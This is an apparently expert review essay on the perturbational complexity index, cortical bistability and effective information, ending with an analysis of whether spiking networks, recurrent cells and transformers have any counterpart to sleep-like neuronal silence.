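In *Parietal rTMS Induced Changes in Cortical Excitability*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave 10 minimally conscious patients repeated magnetic stimulation of the parietal cortex, at 10 pulses per second, for 10 days, followed by a two-week break and 10 days of sham stimulation. Scores on a standard behavioral scale improved more with the real stimulation. The real treatment came first, so the patients had also been recovering for longer when they received the sham.

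Zhang and colleagues assessed cortical excitability before and after each treatment by recording EEG responses to magnetic pulses. The kainate experiments show why a change in excitability alone would not be enough to support the bistability account. A trial would also need to show that high-frequency suppression weakened and that the later part of the response became more complex.

*REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)*, a 2025 protocol with no results yet, describes a pilot trial in healthy volunteers that combines magnetic pulses with EEG measures of complexity. Dexmedetomidine reduces norepinephrine release, so the trial could show whether complexity returns along with norepinephrine as the drug wears off.

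*A Virtual Clinical Trial of Psychedelics to Treat Patients* simulated the effects of LSD and psilocybin in computer models fitted to patients' brain scans. No patient took a drug. The simulated drugs moved brain activity closer to the boundary between order and chaos, especially in models of minimally conscious patients. Mao notes that in conscious volunteers, psilocybin and low-dose ketamine made spontaneous EEG more diverse but did not raise PCI, which stayed high. More diverse spontaneous activity in a patient would therefore not guarantee a more complex response to a pulse, and in the cultures it did not produce one.

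### A direct test

The most direct test would change only what happens after the pulse. In a sleeping animal, experimenters would give the usual pulse and then keep the neurons from falling silent, without waking the animal. If OFF-periods lower PCI, preventing them should make phase locking last longer and raise PCI. In an awake animal, experimenters would impose an OFF-period on the responding areas soon after the pulse, and PCI should fall.

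The light-sensitive mice that Driessen and colleagues used would suit the test in awake animals, but the timing of the light would matter. If the light always turned off at the same moment after the pulse, the neurons might restart together on every trial and remain phase-locked. If that moment varied by tens of milliseconds from trial to trial, and the neurons restarted as soon as the light turned off, averaging across trials would remove most of the fast activity. Comparing the two conditions, with the same average length of silence, would separate the effect of silence from the effect of variable recovery. If the bistability account is right, PCI should fall more when the timing varies.

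The test is harder in sleeping animals. A second stimulus that kept neurons firing would evoke its own response at a fixed time, and that response could raise PCI even if the trace of the first pulse had disappeared. Weakening a potassium current throughout the recording would avoid this problem, provided the animal stayed asleep.

None of these studies carried out either test. The slice experiments come closest, because they raised complexity with drugs that weaken the currents that produce the silence. But those drugs also changed the slice's activity before the pulse, so the loss of silence may not be the only cause of the rise in complexity.

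## Which dynamical property the index detects

PCI does not measure neuronal silence, so a low score could reflect any of several properties that usually change together. These include bistability, the length of the deterministic response, and how much the time course of activity differs between cortical sites. Another is distance from equilibrium, a concept from physics that, in models of the brain, means how one-sided the influences between areas are.

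Deep sleep changes all four, so comparing it with wakefulness cannot separate them. They make different predictions in other cases:

| Case | Predicts a low score | Predicts a high score |
|---|---|---|
| The pulse silences nearby cortex, but distant areas keep responding | Bistability | Length, variety |
| The response lasts long but is the same everywhere | Variety | Length |
| Spontaneous activity looks awake, but a strong pulse causes widespread silence | Bistability | Distance from equilibrium, if estimated from spontaneous activity |

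Recovering stroke patients fit the first case, and their overall responses were complex despite local suppression. In the second case, blocking GABA-B receptors in slices made up-states longer and more regular, and complexity fell. The third case resembles light sleep, in which strong pulses triggered slow waves from a fairly calm EEG. However, that experiment came before PCI and measured neither complexity nor distance from equilibrium.

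In the first two cases, variety raises the score because the score counts distinct patterns. Variety over time matters as well as variety across places. In sleeping rats, PCIst fell mainly because each component changed state less often. Length also contributes because a longer response has room for more patterns. The calculation explains why variety and length matter, but not what makes the waking cortex's responses varied.

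### Effective information

Pigorini and colleagues suggested an answer based on effective information, which measures how much a system's present state affects what happens next. Tononi and Sporns introduced the measure, and *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013) used it to compare small-scale and large-scale descriptions of the same system.

Varley and Hoel (2022), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, explain the procedure. An experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and records which states follow. Effective information is the mutual information between the two, or how much knowing the starting state reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It equals:

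EI = H(all outcomes pooled) − average H(outcomes from one starting state)

H is entropy in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome when the starting state is unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the starting state is known.

Two properties determine the result. Determinism is high if a given state reliably leads to the same outcome. Degeneracy is high if different states lead to the same outcome. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) scales both from 0 to 1. For a system with N states:

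Determinism = 1 − average H(outcomes from one starting state) / log₂N

Degeneracy = 1 − H(all outcomes pooled) / log₂N

EI = log₂N · (determinism − degeneracy)

Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D:

| Rule | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state leads to a different state | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |
| A and B lead to A; C and D lead to C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
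| All four states lead to A | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Every state leads to A, B, C or D at random | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

Under the first rule, the outcome identifies which of the four states came before, which answers two yes-or-no questions. Under the second, it only narrows the previous state to two possibilities. The last two rules both give zero because the past makes no difference to the outcome, which is perfectly predictable under one rule and dominated by noise under the other.

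Even moderate noise substantially reduces effective information. If each state moves to its own successor 70% of the time and to each of the other three states 10% of the time, effective information falls from 2 bits to 0.64.

Pigorini and colleagues argue that a bistable cortex suffers both kinds of loss: degeneracy, because different inputs all end in the same silence, and indeterminism, because the input no longer determines how firing then resumes.

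The two losses are less alike than this summary suggests. If every input ended in an identical silence, effective information would be zero as soon as the silence began, and nothing that happened later, including a random restart, could change that. Phase locking, however, can survive a silence that always ends at the same moment. It therefore measures whether one pulse has the same effect each time, not whether different pulses have different effects.

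The recordings support the claim about determinism better than the claim about degeneracy. Pigorini and colleagues analyzed one stimulated site per patient, so they could not compare the outcomes of different inputs. They inferred convergence from the stereotyped shape of the evoked waves, which resembled spontaneous slow waves. The convergence is probably incomplete, because the waves differed in size and timing between contacts. The sleeping cortex may behave more like the second rule in the table than the third.

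### What PCI leaves out

Experimenters measure PCI by stimulating a few sites many times, starting from whatever state the brain is in. This does not give effective information, which would require putting the brain into each of its possible states. Even a description of the cortex as just 20 areas, each on or off, has more than a million states. Trying each one once, at two-second intervals, would take 24 days.

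In principle, a cortex could also have high PCI without high effective information, or the reverse. If it produced the same elaborate sequence of activity after any pulse, its PCI would be high because the sequence is hard to compress. But its effective information would be low, because the sequence would carry no information about which site the pulse stimulated. A cortex that held whatever pattern a pulse created would have high effective information, since different pulses would have different, reliable effects. Its PCI would be low, because an unchanging pattern compresses easily.

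Real cortex is unlikely to behave like either extreme, because its responses usually depend on the connections of the stimulated site and change over time. PCI could therefore track effective information fairly well without measuring it, though the usual PCI experiments do not test this.

In a practical, reduced version of the test, experimenters could stimulate four sites in random order and check how accurately a computer program identified the site from the activity at each moment after the pulse. Perfect identification would give 2 bits of information about the site. If Pigorini and colleagues are right, accuracy in deep sleep should fall during the OFF-period and stay low after firing resumes, while in wakefulness it should remain high for longer. If accuracy stayed high in sleep, the different inputs would not have converged, even if PCI was low.

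### Low scores without sleep-like silence

The clearest example of a low score without an OFF-period comes from cortex that cannot respond. In *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues (2026) examined nine patients whose brains had been deprived of oxygen. Every patient with UWS had a PCI value at the bottom of the scale, and the patients' spontaneous EEG was often very weak. Widespread damage can explain both findings without bistability.

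The slice experiments and simulations showed that both too much and too little inhibition can lower complexity. According to Destexhe and colleagues, too much stops a perturbation from spreading, while too little causes excessive synchrony. Disinhibited slices also had deep down-states, so only excess inhibition is a clear case of a low score without silence, and the evidence for that case is weaker.

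Seizures suggest that synchrony can reduce complexity while the brain remains highly active. Sarasso and colleagues report that the brain's energy use and its fast synchronized rhythms can persist or increase during seizures, but that complexity falls when people lose consciousness. However, all the seizure studies they list measured the complexity of ongoing activity without stimulation, so the results do not show what PCI would have been.

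A model can separate these possibilities more cleanly. Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, simulated 84 connected brain regions. Each region had two stable states, one active and one quiet, so it was bistable in the mathematical sense. The researchers varied the strength of the connections and stimulated the network:

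| Strength of connections | Typical activity | Effect of a pulse on complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Regions behave almost independently | Little change |
| Intermediate | Groups of regions switch on together in changing combinations | Up to about five times the unstimulated level |
| Strong | Most regions stay active in a stable pattern | Little change |

The regions followed the same equations throughout, so having two stable states did not determine the complexity of the response. With strong connections, complexity hardly rose even though most regions were active, because the pulse could not easily move the network out of its stable pattern.

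This is a limited test of cortical bistability. The model has no adaptation, so a burst of firing does not trigger anything that would later silence the region. Breyton and colleagues also measured complexity over 10 seconds, far longer than the 300 milliseconds that PCI covers. The model does show that a network can fail to give a complex response because its regions are too tightly bound together, whether or not any of them fall silent.

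Another possible cause of low complexity is the loss of feedback through the outer branches of layer 5 pyramidal cells, which researchers have seen in anesthetized rodents. Sarasso and colleagues note that this mechanism still needs testing in sleep and coma. It could also occur alongside bistability, and preventing OFF-periods would then restore only part of the lost complexity.

The low complexity of slices treated with kainate is harder to classify. Sarasso and colleagues think the neurons were still bistable, although their spontaneous activity did not show it. But the silence after each pulse was brief, so the unpredictable timing of the activity that followed may have mattered more.

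### Slow waves without loss of experience

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Sarasso and colleagues list several conditions in which people are conscious even though large, slow waves dominate their EEG:

- Atropine, a drug that blocks some of the effects of acetylcholine, can produce such waves in people who remain conscious.
- Tiagabine, which slows the removal of GABA after its release, can do the same.
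- Some children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, have large slow waves while awake.

Complexity was at waking levels in the studies of tiagabine and Angelman syndrome, and in minimally conscious patients with a mostly slow EEG. Sarasso and colleagues suggest that a few powerful local sources may produce the slow waves while the rest of the cortex behaves as it does in wakefulness. If so, scalp EEG would make the slow waves look more widespread than they are.

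These cases are evidence against treating slow waves as a sign of unconsciousness. However, scalp recordings are weaker evidence about OFF-periods than the spike recordings from awake rodents, in which neurons often paused after a pulse but complexity did not collapse.

Cortex can score low without being bistable, for example when it is unresponsive or overly synchronized. Bistability alone also does not guarantee a low score, because the rest of the network can keep responding during a local OFF-period, and activity that restarts at a consistent time after the pulse can remain locked to it.

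The score will probably be low if most of the responding cortex falls silent and each area restarts at a variable time, because little then remains in the average to raise it except the slow wave. This combination fits deep sleep, propofol anesthesia and many UWS patients well.

### The fluctuation-dissipation theorem

Distance from equilibrium comes from a different line of research. A bead on a weak spring in still water, for example, is at equilibrium. Water molecules keep knocking it out of place, and it drifts back each time. It drifts back the same way after a small push, so an experimenter can predict the effect of the push by watching the bead's spontaneous movements.

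The fluctuation-dissipation theorem makes this precise for any system in thermal equilibrium. In the form that Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues use:

R(t, t′) = (1/T) · ∂C(t, t′)/∂t′

R is how far a small push at time t′ displaces the system at a later time t. C is the correlation between the system's spontaneous activity at the two times, and T is the temperature. In a brain model, the strength of the random input replaces temperature. If the system is out of equilibrium, the two sides of the equation can differ, and the size of the difference indicates how far the system is from equilibrium.

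A model with two areas shows how a mismatch arises:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + noise

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁ + noise

Each area's activity, x, decays towards zero, and both areas receive random input of the same strength. Area 1 drives area 2 through a one-way connection, so their activity tends to rise and fall together.

Applied to this correlation, the theorem would imply influence in both directions. It would predict that a push of size 1 to area 2 displaces area 1 by 0.5·e^(−t), but the true displacement is zero because area 2 has no connection to area 1. It would also predict that area 2's own response is (1 + t/2)·e^(−t) instead of the true e^(−t), which is 50% too high one time unit after the push.

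If the areas influenced each other equally, the predictions would be exact. One-sided influence therefore drives this model out of equilibrium. Stikvoort, Pérez-Ordoyo and colleagues (2025), in *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity*, describe the same idea in terms of detailed balance, which means that a system in equilibrium changes from one state to another as often as it changes back. Out of equilibrium, some changes happen more often in one direction than in the other, so a recording played backwards would look different.

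### Violations of the theorem and PCI

Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues tested whether PCI is higher when the brain violates the theorem more strongly. They took PCI values from earlier stimulation experiments. Separately, they fitted a linear model to several minutes of each subject's spontaneous activity, adjusting the connections in both directions until the model reproduced the correlations between areas, including time-lagged ones. They then calculated how strongly the fitted model violated the theorem.

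| Subjects | Conditions | Correlation between violations and PCI (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mice | Three depths of isoflurane anesthesia | 0.68 |
| 15 healthy people | Awake, then under xenon, propofol or ketamine | 0.84 |
| 17 patients without oxygen deprivation | UWS or minimally conscious state | 0.60 |

In the healthy people, both measures perfectly separated wakefulness and ketamine, under which people had dreamed, from xenon and propofol. The violations, like PCI, therefore did not simply track responsiveness. Among the patients, PCI separated the two diagnoses perfectly and the violations almost perfectly. The researchers calculated the violations without knowing the patients' diagnoses or PCI values.

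The 2026 study did not include natural sleep. *Fluctuation-dissipation of the Kuramoto model on fruit-fly connectomes* (2025) describes earlier work in which the violations were large in wakefulness and much smaller in deep sleep.

These correlations are strong, but any two measures that distinguish conscious from unconscious groups will correlate when researchers pool the groups. A more demanding test is whether the measures also vary together within a group. In the mice, the association remained after the researchers adjusted for depth of anesthesia, though with considerable uncertainty (P = 0.037). In the healthy people, it remained after they adjusted for drug and for anesthesia. But if the analysis treated these as two independent factors, it could not fully remove the group difference, because ketamine differed from the other drugs only during anesthesia. In the patients, the researchers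 found no sign that the relationship differed between diagnoses, but this does not establish that it held within each diagnosis.

The fitted model also cannot represent an OFF-period, because it is linear and has a single steady state. It always returns to that state, and doubling the strength of a push doubles its effect. Cortical bistability depends on a threshold, as in the one-switch model. The theorem concerns pushes too weak to cross that threshold, but PCI experiments often use stronger ones.

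Violating the theorem does not guarantee a complex response either. The two-area model violates it, yet a pulse produces only a brief rise and decay in activity. There is still a mathematical reason to expect some connection between violations and complexity. In a linear model of this type, activity cannot oscillate after a pulse if connections are equal in both directions. One-sided connections can form loops around which activity circulates, producing several waves. This might account for part of the correlation between violations and PCI.

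A network can be out of equilibrium even when recordings of it look close to equilibrium, which complicates the claim that unconscious brains are closer to equilibrium. In the one-switch model with b = 1.2, adaptation always rises during firing and falls during silence, so the cycle has a direction and the network is out of equilibrium. But EEG does not record adaptation, and a recording that showed only regular alternation between activity and silence would look much the same played backwards. Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues therefore describe their result as a measure of effective non-equilibrium in the recorded signals, not of the energy the brain dissipates.

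Stikvoort and colleagues make the stronger claim that asymmetric connections cause the differences in complexity. They fitted models to functional MRI scans and then simulated the pulses. The models of 18 people had on average 1,161 strongly asymmetric pairs of regions in wakefulness and 714 in deep sleep. Asymmetry correlated closely with simulated complexity across these models (ρ = 0.87) and less closely across models of patients and healthy controls (ρ = 0.57).

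Asymmetry may well explain complexity in such models, but Stikvoort and colleagues did not compare their simulated scores with measured PCI. They also fitted the models to fluctuations with cycles of about 14 to 25 seconds. A response that ends within half a second and an OFF-period that lasts a tenth of a second are far too brief to appear in those data.

### Estimating the property without a pulse

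Both approaches would be useful in hospitals if they worked, because magnetic stimulation needs special equipment and trained staff. Breyton and colleagues proposed another measure of spontaneous activity, called fluidity. They calculated how closely the signals from every pair of electrodes varied together in each short stretch of EEG, then compared these patterns across time. Fluidity is high if the brain sometimes returns to an earlier pattern and sometimes switches to a very different one, and low if all the patterns are about equally similar.

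In the simulations, fluidity and the complexity of the response to a pulse peaked at nearly the same connection strength. In recordings from 15 people, fluidity separated those who later reported an experience from those who did not with perfect accuracy, as did PCI.

This result comes from the same 15 people that Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues analyzed, five under each drug, so it does not independently support their findings. Many features of the EEG differ between ketamine and the other two anesthetics, so several measures could separate the drugs in such a small sample without reflecting a common property. The next step would be to test the measures on people and conditions that neither research group used to develop them.

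Other measures from the same study gave different results. The number of distinct activity patterns was lower under all three anesthetics, including ketamine, than during the same person's wakefulness. In the simulations, spontaneous activity stayed complex when connections were strong, even though a pulse then had little effect. "Complex activity" can therefore mean different things, and complex spontaneous activity does not guarantee a complex response to a pulse.

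Two areas can vary together because one influences the other or because a third drives both. Stimulating with a pulse helps to distinguish these cases because the experimenter knows where the activity started, an advantage that better analysis of spontaneous activity may not overcome. Of the 182 studies that Sarasso and colleagues reviewed, only 23 used stimulation, and the rest relied on observation alone. Spontaneous activity may also fail to reveal latent bistability. The best test of the new measures would be cases in which spontaneous activity resembles wakefulness but PCI is low.

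### Two readings of the link to consciousness

Even if widespread bistability causes both low PCI and the loss of experience in deep sleep, there are two ways to understand the connection.

On a constitutive reading, bistability removes part of what experience consists of. Integrated information theory supports this reading, as does Tononi and Edelman's earlier dynamic core hypothesis. As Sarasso and colleagues summarize it, the hypothesis holds that neurons contribute directly to experience only if they belong to a group that becomes integrated within hundreds of milliseconds and is capable of many different states. If experience is this kind of organization, a cortex in which every input ends in the same silent state has lost part of what makes it conscious.

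On an enabling reading, bistability removes a condition that experience needs in brains, but experience itself consists in something else. For example, experience might consist in making information available to many parts of the brain, which takes time and well-coordinated signals. Pigorini and colleagues suggest that OFF-periods could disrupt re-entry, the back-and-forth signaling between areas, because each area resumes firing out of step with the others. Bistability would then interrupt consciousness as a faulty transmitter interrupts a radio program, by disrupting something it depends on.

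Sarasso and colleagues compare perturbational complexity with a heart's ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. Ejection fraction is a rough guide to how well the heart can support circulation, and complexity may likewise be a rough guide to a brain's capacity for consciousness. Pigorini and colleagues similarly state that bistability does not directly index the level of consciousness.

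The enabling and constitutive readings differ most over a brain with high PCI and no experience. Such a brain is compatible with the enabling reading, because some other necessary condition might be missing. It would be a serious problem for the constitutive reading if its high score reflected the right kind of causal organization. A defender could reply that the score did not reflect this, since PCI does not measure effective information. Nobody knows whether any of the UWS patients with high scores lack experience.

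They also differ in how far the findings apply beyond the brain. If experience consists in a certain causal organization, any system without that organization would lack experience, whatever the reason. If bistability only disables something that brains need, whether a differently built system is bistable might not matter.

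## Whether artificial networks have a counterpart to bistability

A low PCI score in a sleeping person has a likely cause, which is that neurons fall silent after the pulse and restart at variable times. An artificial network could get a low score for the same reason only if it could fall silent in the same way. Four tests would show whether it has a counterpart to cortical bistability:

1. Activity triggers its own suppression through a slower variable, as firing does through adaptation.
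2. The suppression spreads to other parts of the network that could have carried the response.
3. When activity recovers, it no longer depends on the input that came before the suppression.
4. The same network can enter and leave this regime while its connections stay the same.

The first test excludes networks that go quiet only because someone switches off their input. The second and third follow from two findings. In the brain recordings, a local silence often left a complex response elsewhere, and in the one-switch model, the trace of the pulse survived a silence that always ended at the same moment. The fourth test distinguishes a change of state, such as falling asleep, from damage.

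### Spiking networks

Most networks in artificial intelligence consist of units that output a number. The units of a spiking network fire at particular moments, as neurons do, and many versions include adaptation. The two spiking modules that Cattani and colleagues simulated pass all four tests. With the same connections, stronger adaptation interrupted the exchange between the modules after a pulse, and the activity that followed no longer had fixed timing.

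Goldman and colleagues produced a similar switch in their model of the whole cortex. With no adaptation current, the model's activity resembled wakefulness. With the adaptation current at 60 picoamperes and the same fiber map, the model alternated between firing and near silence, as in deep sleep.

They then stimulated the right premotor region for 50 milliseconds. The response spread to more regions and lasted longer in the wake-like state, while in the sleep-like state it was larger but mostly local. PCI also varied more from run to run in the sleep-like state. They suggest this means the network encoded the stimulus less reliably. They did not measure phase locking after the silence, so their evidence on the third test is indirect.

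*Characterizing sleep stages through the complexity--weighted-entropy plane in human intracranial data* (2025) reports that stronger adaptation in a whole-brain model lowered the entropy of the activity but raised its complexity. Complexity measures of this type usually give low values to both perfect order and pure noise, so a slow alternation can score higher than irregular firing. The result does not contradict Goldman's, but it means that sleep-like activity can be more complex by some measures.

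### Networks that learn and then sleep

These simulations imitate brain tissue and perform no task. A group of Italian physicists has built spiking networks that learn to recognize images and then go through a phase of slow oscillations. Capone, Pastorelli and colleagues (2018) trained one of these networks on pictures of handwritten digits in *Sleep-like slow oscillations improve visual classification through synaptic homeostasis and memory association*. Features of each picture activated some of 324 simulated thalamic cells, and an extra "contextual" input selected 20 cortical neurons to represent that picture. Synapses strengthened when one neuron fired shortly before another.

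To start the sleep phase, the researchers removed the pictures, added background noise, raised adaptation and weakened cortical inhibition. The cortical neurons then alternated between silence and up-states lasting a few hundred milliseconds. In an up-state, the neurons for one picture activated the thalamic cells that had responded to it, and these cells activated cortical neurons for similar pictures. Connections between neurons for different pictures of the same digit grew stronger, while the strongest connections, among neurons for a single picture, weakened.

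The network had seen only three examples of each digit. After 3,000 seconds of simulated sleep, its accuracy on new pictures had risen from 58% to 64%. The gain was smaller without feedback from cortex to thalamus. When Capone and colleagues replaced the slow oscillation with wake-like activity, the synapses hardly changed.

Later models extended this work:

| Study | How the sleep phase differs from wakefulness | Main effect of sleep |
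|---|---|---|
| Capone and colleagues | Stronger adaptation, weaker inhibition | Accuracy on digits rose from 58% to 64% |
| Golosio and colleagues | Changes in adaptation and excitatory conductance | Recovered accuracy lost to noise during training |
| De Luca and colleagues | No connections between the two cortical areas in NREM sleep | Less firing and weaker synapses, with no loss of accuracy |
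| Tonielli and colleagues | Stronger adaptation, weaker inhibition | Accuracy on digits rose from 59.7% to 69.6% |

In *Thalamo-cortical spiking model of incremental learning combining perception, context and NREM-sleep* (Golosio, De Luca and colleagues, 2020), the contextual input varied in strength, so the network learned some pictures much more strongly than others. Slow oscillations evened out these differences. In *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues, 2026), the connections between cortex and thalamus could also change during sleep. This improved accuracy more than changes within the cortex alone, and it reduced the network's estimated energy use by about 18%, compared with about 10% for cortical changes alone.

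All four models include adaptation, the slow variable that the first test requires. Whether they pass the second test is less clear. In Capone's network, groups of neurons for different digits tended to have their up-states at different times, so a silence in one group did not necessarily spread to the rest. The studies measured learning, firing and energy use, but not how long a pulse affected the network, so it is unknown whether the models pass the third test.

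The fourth test is a problem for all of them as they stand. Capone and colleagues cut the strength of inhibitory synapses to an eighth for the sleep phase, and learning changed other synapses while the network slept. In Tonielli's network, cortical firing fell during sleep from about 5 spikes per second to 0.2 as synapses weakened, so the network was somewhat different when it woke. An experimenter could avoid both problems by keeping the synapses fixed and changing only adaptation, if the network still oscillated.

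The model in *NREM and REM* (De Luca, Tonielli and colleagues, 2022) fails the fourth test more clearly. It disconnects the two cortical areas during NREM sleep to imitate the loss of communication that magnetic stimulation had revealed in sleeping people. The model therefore assumes the breakdown that the bistability account is meant to explain.

The sleep phase also plays a different role in these models than OFF-periods do in the account of low PCI. The benefit comes from the up-states, when neurons fire together and their synapses change. Capone and colleagues assume that down-states give real cells time for maintenance, but they do not model this. A network could therefore benefit from its slow oscillations even if its down-states did not erase the trace of a recent input.

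### Memory cells that are "bistable"

A recurrent network handles a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, designed a unit for such networks that is bistable in the mathematical sense. Its state h changes at each step to:

c·h + (1 − c)·tanh(input + a·h)

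The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The value of c, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the cell changes, and a, between 0 and 2, sets how strongly it reinforces its own state. Both can vary with the input.

If a is 1.5 and there is no input, the cell settles at either 0.86 or −0.86. A brief input can push it from one value to the other, and it then holds the new value indefinitely. If a is 0.5, the only stable value is zero. With c also at 0.5, a cell that starts at 0.86 falls below 0.05 within ten steps.

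Vecoven and colleagues tested how well such cells remember. They gave networks a sequence of random numbers and asked for the first number after the last had arrived. An error of 1 is no better than always answering zero:

| Length of sequence | Bistable cells | Bistable cells that adjust one another | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.0013 | 0.0007 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
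| 600 | 0.16 | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When given 600 numbers, two standard recurrent cells, GRU and LSTM, learned essentially nothing about the first number, while the bistable cells that adjust one another recalled it almost perfectly.

The bistable memory cell holds a bit of information because nothing pushes it out of its state, whereas sleeping cortex loses information because its own activity pushes it into silence. The cell fails the first three tests and passes part of the fourth, since an input can change a and so switch the cell between storing and forgetting without changing the connection weights.

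Two other features of recurrent networks, fading memory and saturation, partly match bistability. When a is low, the trace of an input disappears, as the third test requires. But it fades however active the cell was, and no burst is needed to start the fading. A unit saturates when its input is strong enough to push tanh close to its limit. Inputs of 5 and 10 then produce nearly the same output, much as different pulses may all lead to the same silence. However, a saturated unit is at full output, and it responds normally again as soon as its total input falls.

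A recurrent network could in principle have a real counterpart to bistability. A GRU unit that very slowly tracked the activity of a group of other units and inhibited them would act as adaptation. A GRU also has a gate that scales how much each unit affects the others, so an input could strengthen or weaken this inhibition while the weights stayed fixed. With some noise to vary the restart time, such a network might pass all four tests. Training on a memory task would probably not produce such a network, because periodically erasing its recent input would make it do badly on the task.

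Researchers also use recurrent networks to model brain recordings. In *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics* (2025), a network modeled recordings from the brain's surface, and its response changed markedly between wakefulness, anesthesia and recovery. Such networks are useful for studying the brain's responsiveness, but the change came from the brain being modeled, so it is not evidence that networks trained for other purposes have similar states.

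### Why a transformer does not tire

Most large language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a long list of numbers called activations. The activations pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and further calculations transform the result. At the end of this forward pass, the model gives a probability for every possible next token.

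Each layer of a transformer computes once per pass. Adaptation requires a unit's activity to suppress that same unit later, so it cannot occur within a single pass. A later layer can cancel what an earlier one added, but this is ordinary inhibition of one unit's effect by another, with no slow build-up.

Transformers also rescale their activations within each layer, so if some values become very large, the others become relatively smaller. This resembles fast inhibition and depends only on the current activations. Each layer adds its result to the activations it receives, so a silent layer would pass them on unchanged.

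To write a text, the model repeats the forward pass for every new token. In each pass, attention has access to stored information about all the earlier tokens in the context window, the stretch of text the model can use at once. This information does not weaken with use, so it shows no fatigue from one pass to the next. The stored values for the first word of a prompt are the same after a thousand uses as after one.

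If an experimenter wipes out all the activity belonging to the 50th token, the model can still use the stored values for the first 49 when it processes the 51st. If the experimenter only alters the 50th token's activations, the changes carry into the stored values in every later layer, where all later tokens can use them. No silent period erases this trace of the pulse, though the model may give it little weight.

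Shin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Why large language models cannot possess consciousness*, describe transformers as stateless because the internal state resets after each token. Transformers have no hidden state that changes continuously from one token to the next the way a neuron's membrane voltage does, but stored context still lets earlier tokens affect later ones. The model loses text that no longer fits in the context window, but this depends on the length of the text, not on how strongly the network responded to it.

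The closest thing to adaptation in everyday use is the repetition penalty, which some programs that run language models apply outside the network. It lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, and the user can switch it on or off without changing the network's weights. However, it fails the second and third tests because it suppresses particular tokens and doesn't change the network's internal activity.

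Some language models are not transformers. Mamba, for example, compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state that it updates at each token. Such models can lose information about that text, so the comparison with recurrent networks fits them better than it fits transformers.

### Damping, compensation and loops

Three other things that can happen in a transformer look somewhat like the loss of a response.

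A small pulse added to a network's activations may become a smaller share of the signal as it passes through the layers. If the pulse has length 1 and the activations have length 100, it is 1% of the signal. If later layers increase the total length to 400 without amplifying the pulse, its share drops to 0.25%. Different small pulses may then have almost the same outcome, which is a form of degeneracy. But the pulse has not triggered any suppression, and a stronger pulse might still change the outcome, whereas in bistable cortex a stronger pulse tends to cause a deeper silence.

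Later layers may also compensate when an experimenter disables part of a network. Shin and colleagues removed one attention head, a single unit of the attention mechanism, from the first layer of a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of possible next tokens across which the model's prediction is spread. In four of five test sentences, perplexity changed by less than one. In the fifth, it rose from 137 to 148.

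These results could mean that later layers compensated for the removed head, or that the head had contributed little in the first place. To tell which, an experimenter would have to check whether later layers changed their output after the removal. In either case, the model kept working, whereas an OFF-period interrupts the response. Compensation could still lower a PCI-like score, because if later layers cancel a perturbation, there is little left to record.

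Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, and this is the only one of the three cases in which something builds up over time. Each repetition adds another copy to the context, which can make the next repetition more likely. Different prompts can end in the same loop, and the original prompt may have little influence on what follows. But the build-up reinforces the activity instead of opposing it. The network also keeps computing at every token, and the prompt remains available as long as it fits in the context window.

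*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2025) introduces a measure that reliably detects repetition and other degenerate text. It describes how a text's structure, as represented by the model, recurs over long stretches. The measure could help identify loops, but it does not show how a perturbation spreads through the network, and a loop is closer to overly regular activity than to silence.

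### Experiments that perturb language models

Several recent experiments go by names that suggest a test like PCI. Three of them disturbed language models in quite different ways:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Removed one attention head from GPT-2 | Perplexity on five sentences |
| Ugail and Howard | Changed the prompt or the randomness of the output, or damaged late layers of GPT-2-medium | Fluctuations of activations in earlier layers |
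| Hughes and Nguyen | Changed the prompt, context or randomness of GPT-5.2 Pro | Scores for its answers about itself |

None of these is comparable to PCI, which requires applying a brief pulse to an otherwise undisturbed network and recording how the effects spread. Removing a head is more like making a small lesion, and perplexity measures only the final output.

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) came closer in one respect, because they recorded activity inside the network. They followed 128 activation values while GPT-2-medium wrote 256 tokens, and repeated this 15 times in each of five conditions. Their index combines how long fluctuations persist with how much the synchrony among the values varies. It was highest when the model answered reasoning questions (0.41) and lowest when it was prompted to repeat a word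 or phrase (−0.58). It was −0.19 when the output was very random.

Only the difference between reasoning and very random output was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The published figures are also inconsistent, because the means and standard errors for reasoning and repetition imply a t-value of about 8, but the paper reports 2.48. The index also scores persistence highest at a value typical of waking EEG, so the comparison with the brain is partly built into it.

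In two of the conditions, Ugail and Howard damaged layers 20 to 23 by removing attention heads or adding noise to the weights, but they recorded from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, which come earlier in the forward pass. The damage could affect those earlier layers only by changing the words the model wrote, which it then processed as context. The experiment therefore did not measure how a disturbance spreads from one layer to the next.

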